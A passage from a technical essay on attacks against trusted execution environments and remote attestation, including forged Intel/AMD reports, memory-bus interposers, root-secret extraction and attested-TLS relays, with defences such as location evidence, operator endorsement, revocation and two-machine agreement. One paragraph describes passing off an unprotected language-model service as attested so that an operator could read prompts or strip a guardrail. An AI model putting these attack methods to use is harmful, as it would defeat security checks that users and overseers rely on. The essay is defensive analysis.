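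Neither the attestation nor the hash would expose an impostor vehicle. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that a separate party check each condition and sign the result with its own key. At the junction, the ambulance service could confirm that the vehicle is on an emergency call, and the verifier could confirm the state of the roadside unit. Each signature would cover the same request identifier and an expiry time, so nobody could reuse it for another request.

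All these signatures would have to arrive before the ambulance does. The ambulance service could sign for every junction on the route when the vehicle sets out, which would save time at each junction, but those signatures would have to stay valid for most of the journey. If the service cancelled the call during the journey, the controller could still accept the signatures unless it had received the cancellation.

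## Attestation that is forged or misdirected

A valid attestation report may not come from the enclave it describes, a possibility excluded from the earlier cases. Since September 2025, researchers have forged valid reports on Intel and AMD servers. They have also shown that a client can receive a genuine report while its connection ends at an attacker's computer.

Suppose the constructor for the 10,000-dollar transfer runs in an enclave at a hosting company. The bank's execution gate makes the transfer when it receives a valid report containing the decision "approve". An attacker, perhaps a technician at the hosting company or an intruder in its systems, wants the gate to make a transfer that the constructor would reject.

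### Devices on the memory bus

A server's processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or disrupt the traffic between the processor and the module.

Intel's first SGX processors, made for personal computers, protected only a small amount of memory. The server versions raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte by using a simpler form of encryption. With this encryption, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. The encryption also does not ensure that memory holds the latest data written to it.

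Four attacks exploit these weaknesses:

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Cost of device | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Signing keys for SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to memory protected by SGX or SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Signing keys for SGX and TDX reports, and secrets from SEV-SNP enclaves |
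| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Old data treated as current on all three, and false measurements in TDX reports |

In each case, somebody has to open the server and fit the device. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, suggests that maintenance staff or a government could do this without leaving a trace. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses when a switch is flipped.

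### A stolen signing key

*WireTap* used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools.

Intel certifies a key for each individual machine, and one such key has been extracted from a fully patched machine whose certificate had Intel's best status, "UpToDate". An attacker with this key can approve their own attestation keys, then sign reports with any contents on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the extraction time at about 15 minutes and adds that a TDX report with nonsensical measurements passed verification.

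Such a report would also pass the checks at the bank's gate. Its certificates lead back to Intel and its patch status is current. The attacker copies in the expected measurement *m* and computes *d* from the gate's nonce, without running the constructor. If the gate separately checks the fraud service's signature, the attacker cannot invent a low risk score, but can still attach "approve" to a genuine high one.

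Nvidia's graphics chips also produce attestation reports, which AI services use to show that a model runs on protected hardware. Chuang and colleagues presented one computer's Nvidia report as if it belonged to another. They then ran the front end of a language-model service without TEE protection, and it still passed the check. An operator who did this could read users' prompts or remove a guardrail that the service claimed to run.

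On AMD's newest servers, researchers extracted a key that a program inside the enclave used to sign messages, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. An attacker with the signing key of an oracle like Town Crier could make a smart contract accept any price.

### Old memory read as current

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that stops chosen writes from reaching memory. The old contents stay in place, and the processor can still decrypt them, so it detects no error. The attacker must control the server's software and visit the machine once, briefly, to install the device. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

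This can undo an input the enclave has already checked and accepted. Suppose the constructor's memory lists a customer's regulatory status as "clear". At noon, a signed notice of a restriction arrives. The constructor verifies the signature and writes "restricted" over the old status, but the interposer discards the write. When somebody requests a transfer at one o'clock, the constructor reads "clear" and approves it.

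The attestation report for that decision is genuine and contains the gate's new nonce, the real request and the approved measurement. An input record such as EXIA's could show that the notice entered the enclave, but not that the new status reached memory. Fetching the status again for each request would leave less old data for an attacker to restore, but the new data may pass through the same memory.

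A gate that runs in an enclave has a similar problem. If an attacker blocks the write that marks one of Das's single-use approvals as spent, the gate may accept the approval again and pay another 10,000 dollars. The bank could prevent this by keeping the list of completed payments on a separate machine that the attacker cannot reach.

On Intel TDX, DDRop can also produce a false report without a stolen key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a malicious program, then replaces its recorded measurement with that of the approved constructor. When the malicious program asks for a report, the platform signs the false measurement. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that TDX's optional mode with stronger memory protection does not prevent this forgery.

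In TDX's default mode, an attacker can also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. The attacker can then copy the machine's memory and restore the original settings. The victim's attestation status stays the same, so a verifier checking that debugging is off would find nothing wrong.

### A root secret extracted by software

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a server with old, vulnerable firmware cannot pass itself off as an updated one. Each chip contains a root secret *S*. For firmware version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, the chip derives a secret

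*K*ᵥ = *S* hashed 255 − *v* times,

and builds its signing key from such secrets, one for each layer of firmware. Hashing *K*₁₁ once gives *K*₁₀, but nobody can reverse the hash to get from *K*₁₀ to *K*₁₁. An intruder who breaks into version 10 can therefore sign as version 10 or earlier, but not as version 11.

This protection fails if the intruder obtains *S*. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained it on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The intruder doesn't need physical access, but does need full control of the server's software and a way to install old firmware, which the server's remote-management system can provide. A flaw in how the old firmware loads lets the intruder run code on AMD's secure processor. The second part of the attack, called BadFuse, then recovers *S*, because the chip restricts reading the secret but not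 writing to the circuits that store it.

Shen and Qin reported the loading flaw to AMD in January 2026 and BadFuse in April. AMD asked them to keep the loading flaw confidential until 12 May.

An attacker with *S* can forge reports for any firmware version, so raising the minimum version would not help. Even a gate that requires the latest patches would accept a forged report from a server running vulnerable firmware, or one that the attacker had written without starting an enclave. The secret stays the same for the life of the chip, so someone who controlled the server last year could still be forging its reports. The bank's simplest defence is to stop accepting reports from Milan chips.

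Later attacks show that the problem extends beyond one secret on one generation of chips. *Fabricked* (2026) explains that AMD lets motherboard makers configure much of the internal network connecting the processor to memory, and relies on the secure processor to check the configuration. In *Mior* (2026), malicious software misdirects the secure processor's memory traffic, which leaves important protections uninitialised. The host can then read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack on AMD processors, which recovers data from protected virtual machines through the cache.

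### A genuine report for the wrong connection

An attacker who can use someone else's genuine report does not need to forge one. Attested TLS combines attestation with the encryption protocol TLS so that a client can confirm that its connection ends in the expected enclave. Many designs exchange the report during the handshake, the opening messages in which the two sides agree on keys.

Suppose the bank's gate is connecting to the constructor, and an attacker controls the network between them. In the simplest relay, the report contains only the gate's nonce:

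1. The gate opens a connection and sends its nonce. The attacker answers in place of the constructor.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real constructor and passes on the nonce.
3. The constructor returns a genuine report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the gate.
5. The gate verifies the report and accepts the connection, although the other end is the attacker's computer.

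The nonce proves that the report is new, but not that the enclave holds the keys to this connection. A stronger design includes the connection's public key in the report, so the attacker would need the matching private key. Sardar (2026) points out that somebody outside the enclave may have that key, for instance because an operator supplied it after the enclave started or a bug leaked it. The vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-33697* describes this weakness in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in enclaves.

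A connection can also reach the wrong server without a relay. Usama and Peg (2026) describe designs in which no ordinary certificate identifies the server and the measurement does not cover its name. In these designs, a connection meant for one data centre can end at an enclave in another that runs the same program. The bank might reach a test copy of the constructor with an old list of restrictions, or a copy on a machine that an attacker can open.

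The researchers, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection. None prevented a relay, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Cocos AI's account, *TLS and TEEs*, lists four affected implementations: Cocos AI, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium.

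Meta had already changed its system after the audit by Trail of Bits. Every report now includes a nonce, a random value from the client's side of the TLS connection, which Trail of Bits considers enough to tie the report to that connection. The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old report. But the relay above succeeds with a new nonce each time, so the nonce cannot prevent it unless the report also depends on something the attacker lacks. Sardar (2026) notes that the vulnerability remained despite the audit.

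*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by the confidential computing company Anjuna, accepts the finding but disputes headlines that called the core of confidential computing broken. It argues that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is a fair description of this flaw, so changing the protocol can fix it without new chips. The bank still has to find out which protocol its supplier uses.

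One proposed fix is to attest after the handshake, when both ends share a secret unique to that connection, and to tie the report to that secret. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so a report made for one does not match the other. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), an Internet-Draft by the researchers and others, says only that this approach "may prevent relay attacks". It also finds that a revised method for attesting during the handshake still fails because it uses no shared secret.

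The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and Edgeless Systems gave its own advisory a score of 7.4 in July 2026. The draft compares these scores with those of other attacks and concludes that attested TLS is less mature than the rest of the field. The comparison is misleading because it lists no scores for TEE.fail or WireTap. Intel created no vulnerability entries for these attacks because it does not promise protection against physical attacks, so the missing scores do not mean that Intel found them harmless. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the draft, announces further vulnerabilities with expected scores of up to 9.8.

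The damage from a relay depends on how the gate uses the connection. If the gate attests the constructor once and then acts on every message it receives, the attacker can read the customer's data and send "approve" for any transfer. If the gate instead requires a report for every decision, with the nonce, request and decision hashed into it, the attacker can forward the constructor's decision but cannot change it or the request. The attacker could still read the data and delay the answer.

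### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD encrypt memory partly to protect it from someone who removes a module and reads its contents, but they do not promise to stop someone who tampers with the memory bus while the machine is running. Intel (2025) states that its server encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data when the attacker has physical access, and refers to a 2021 document that set out the same limits. Intel did not change this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise says that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation.

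Excluding physical attacks is a consistent position, but many customers choose TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid report join, regardless of where the machine is. The bank's TEE may therefore protect the constructor from an intruder in the hosting company's software, but not from a technician with an interposer. The exclusion doesn't cover BadFuse or Mior, which need no physical access.

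Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption with an update to existing processors, and new hardware will take time. Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode against Battering RAM, but DDRop can produce false measurements in that mode too. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reports new protection inside AMD's silicon. The announcement appears to concern the Versal range of programmable chips, not EPYC server processors, and protection inside a chip would not by itself secure the memory traffic outside it.

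### Evidence of where the machine is

Until the hardware improves, the gate can require evidence that the machine is somewhere attackers are unlikely to reach. An ordinary attestation report identifies the program and the chip but not the building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. The verifier checks that the enclave's report and the TPM quote describe the same machine, so an attacker cannot combine a report from a machine elsewhere with a quote from one in a data centre.

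The method relies on the provider to guard its buildings. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That is plausible for a large cloud company, but a single dishonest employee could still attack the machines, or a court could order the company to do so. Their prototype uses Intel TDX because AMD's reports lack some of the measurements needed for the comparison.

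A physical TPM also takes about 550 milliseconds to produce a quote, according to a figure from the Proof of Cloud work cited in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). That delay is acceptable for a bank transfer, but an ambulance at 110 km/h would travel nearly 17 metres in that time.

An alliance of companies, also called Proof of Cloud, instead sends people to confirm where particular machines are. It plans to publish the results in a register that nobody can alter unnoticed. According to the Ethereum forum post, only the human inspections were in operation when the post appeared in 2026, and the register had no public interface for programs to query. An inspection also cannot show what happens to a machine afterwards.

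### Endorsement by the operator

Sakurai's TEE Anchor avoids the TPM. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. The verifier first checks the attestation report as usual and then compares the identifier in the report, or in the chip maker's certificate, with the one the organisation signed. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The tool also supports AMD and Arm, though Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator.

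If an attacker uses TEE.fail to steal a key from an Intel server at home, Intel's certificate still ties that key to the attacker's chip. The chip is not on the bank's approved list, so the gate rejects the report. To get past the check, the attacker has to reach a machine inside the trusted organisation. Sakurai assumes this is impossible and leaves dishonest staff and tampering during delivery outside the design.

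BadFuse weakens that assumption because it doesn't require anyone to enter the building. If an intruder uses software to extract the root secret of an endorsed Milan server, reports forged with that secret carry an approved identifier and pass both checks.

TEE Anchor offers little protection against the simple relay, either. The attacker forwards a genuine report from the approved machine, so the identifier matches even though the connection ends at a different machine. Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor helps when the report also covers the connection's key, since an attacker would then have to steal that key from a guarded machine. But this argument does not apply to keys that leak through bugs in the enclave's program, one of the cases Sardar warns about.

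Other forms of endorsement depend on the chip maker or cloud provider. AMD can issue a signing key that identifies a registered cloud provider, and Intel has published a scheme for owners to endorse their machines. The forum post reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's attestation already identified the operator, while Google's reports for TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines did not. According to the post, a private machine running Google's published firmware could produce a TDX report that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

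An endorsement is useful only if the bank trusts the organisation that signs it. If the hosting company is the suspected attacker, its certificate confirms that the suspect has possession of the machine.

### Revoking a stolen key

When a chip maker learns that someone has stolen a key, it can add the key's certificate to a revocation list. A bot built to demonstrate TEE.fail issued false reports signed with a genuine key. In November 2025, Intel revoked that key's certificate and asked verifiers to download the new list. Intel warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot would keep accepting the forgeries because it used a stored copy of the old list. Verification tools accepted Nikon's cancelled camera certificates for a similar reason.

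The bot was public, so Intel knew which key to revoke. A thief who uses a key for one large transfer leaves Intel less evidence for identifying it, and the money may be gone before anyone reports the theft. With TEE Anchor, the organisation can withdraw its own endorsement without waiting for the chip maker, but it also has to know which machine is compromised. The gate also needs a rule for when it cannot download a current revocation list. Halting is safer for a large transfer, but a stored list that is only a few hours old might be acceptable for a small one.

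### Requiring two machines to agree

The bank could run the same constructor on an Intel server at one company and an AMD server at another, and have the gate pay only if both approve. Each machine would produce its own report on the same request. A single stolen key would no longer be enough to get a payment through, and a disagreement would alert the bank that something was wrong.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising either machine, independently of the other. The chance of compromising both, and so forging an approval, is

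0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Both machines hold the customer's data, however, so the chance that the attacker can read the data from at least one rises to

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199,

or about 2%. The forum post makes this distinction in general terms: adding operators makes tampering easier to detect but gives secrets more places to leak. Splitting the data so that neither machine holds all of it can reduce the leak, at the cost of slower computation.

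Using chips from different makers does not guarantee that the two servers will fail independently. DDRop affects both Intel and AMD, so a technician with access to both servers could attack them with the same kind of device. Separate companies, buildings and staff matter at least as much as separate chip brands. The two constructors also need the same inputs at the same moment, because a regulatory notice that reaches one a second earlier could make them disagree and stop a valid transfer. If both run the program that mistakes euros for dollars, they will agree on the wrong answer, and both attestation reports will still be genuine.
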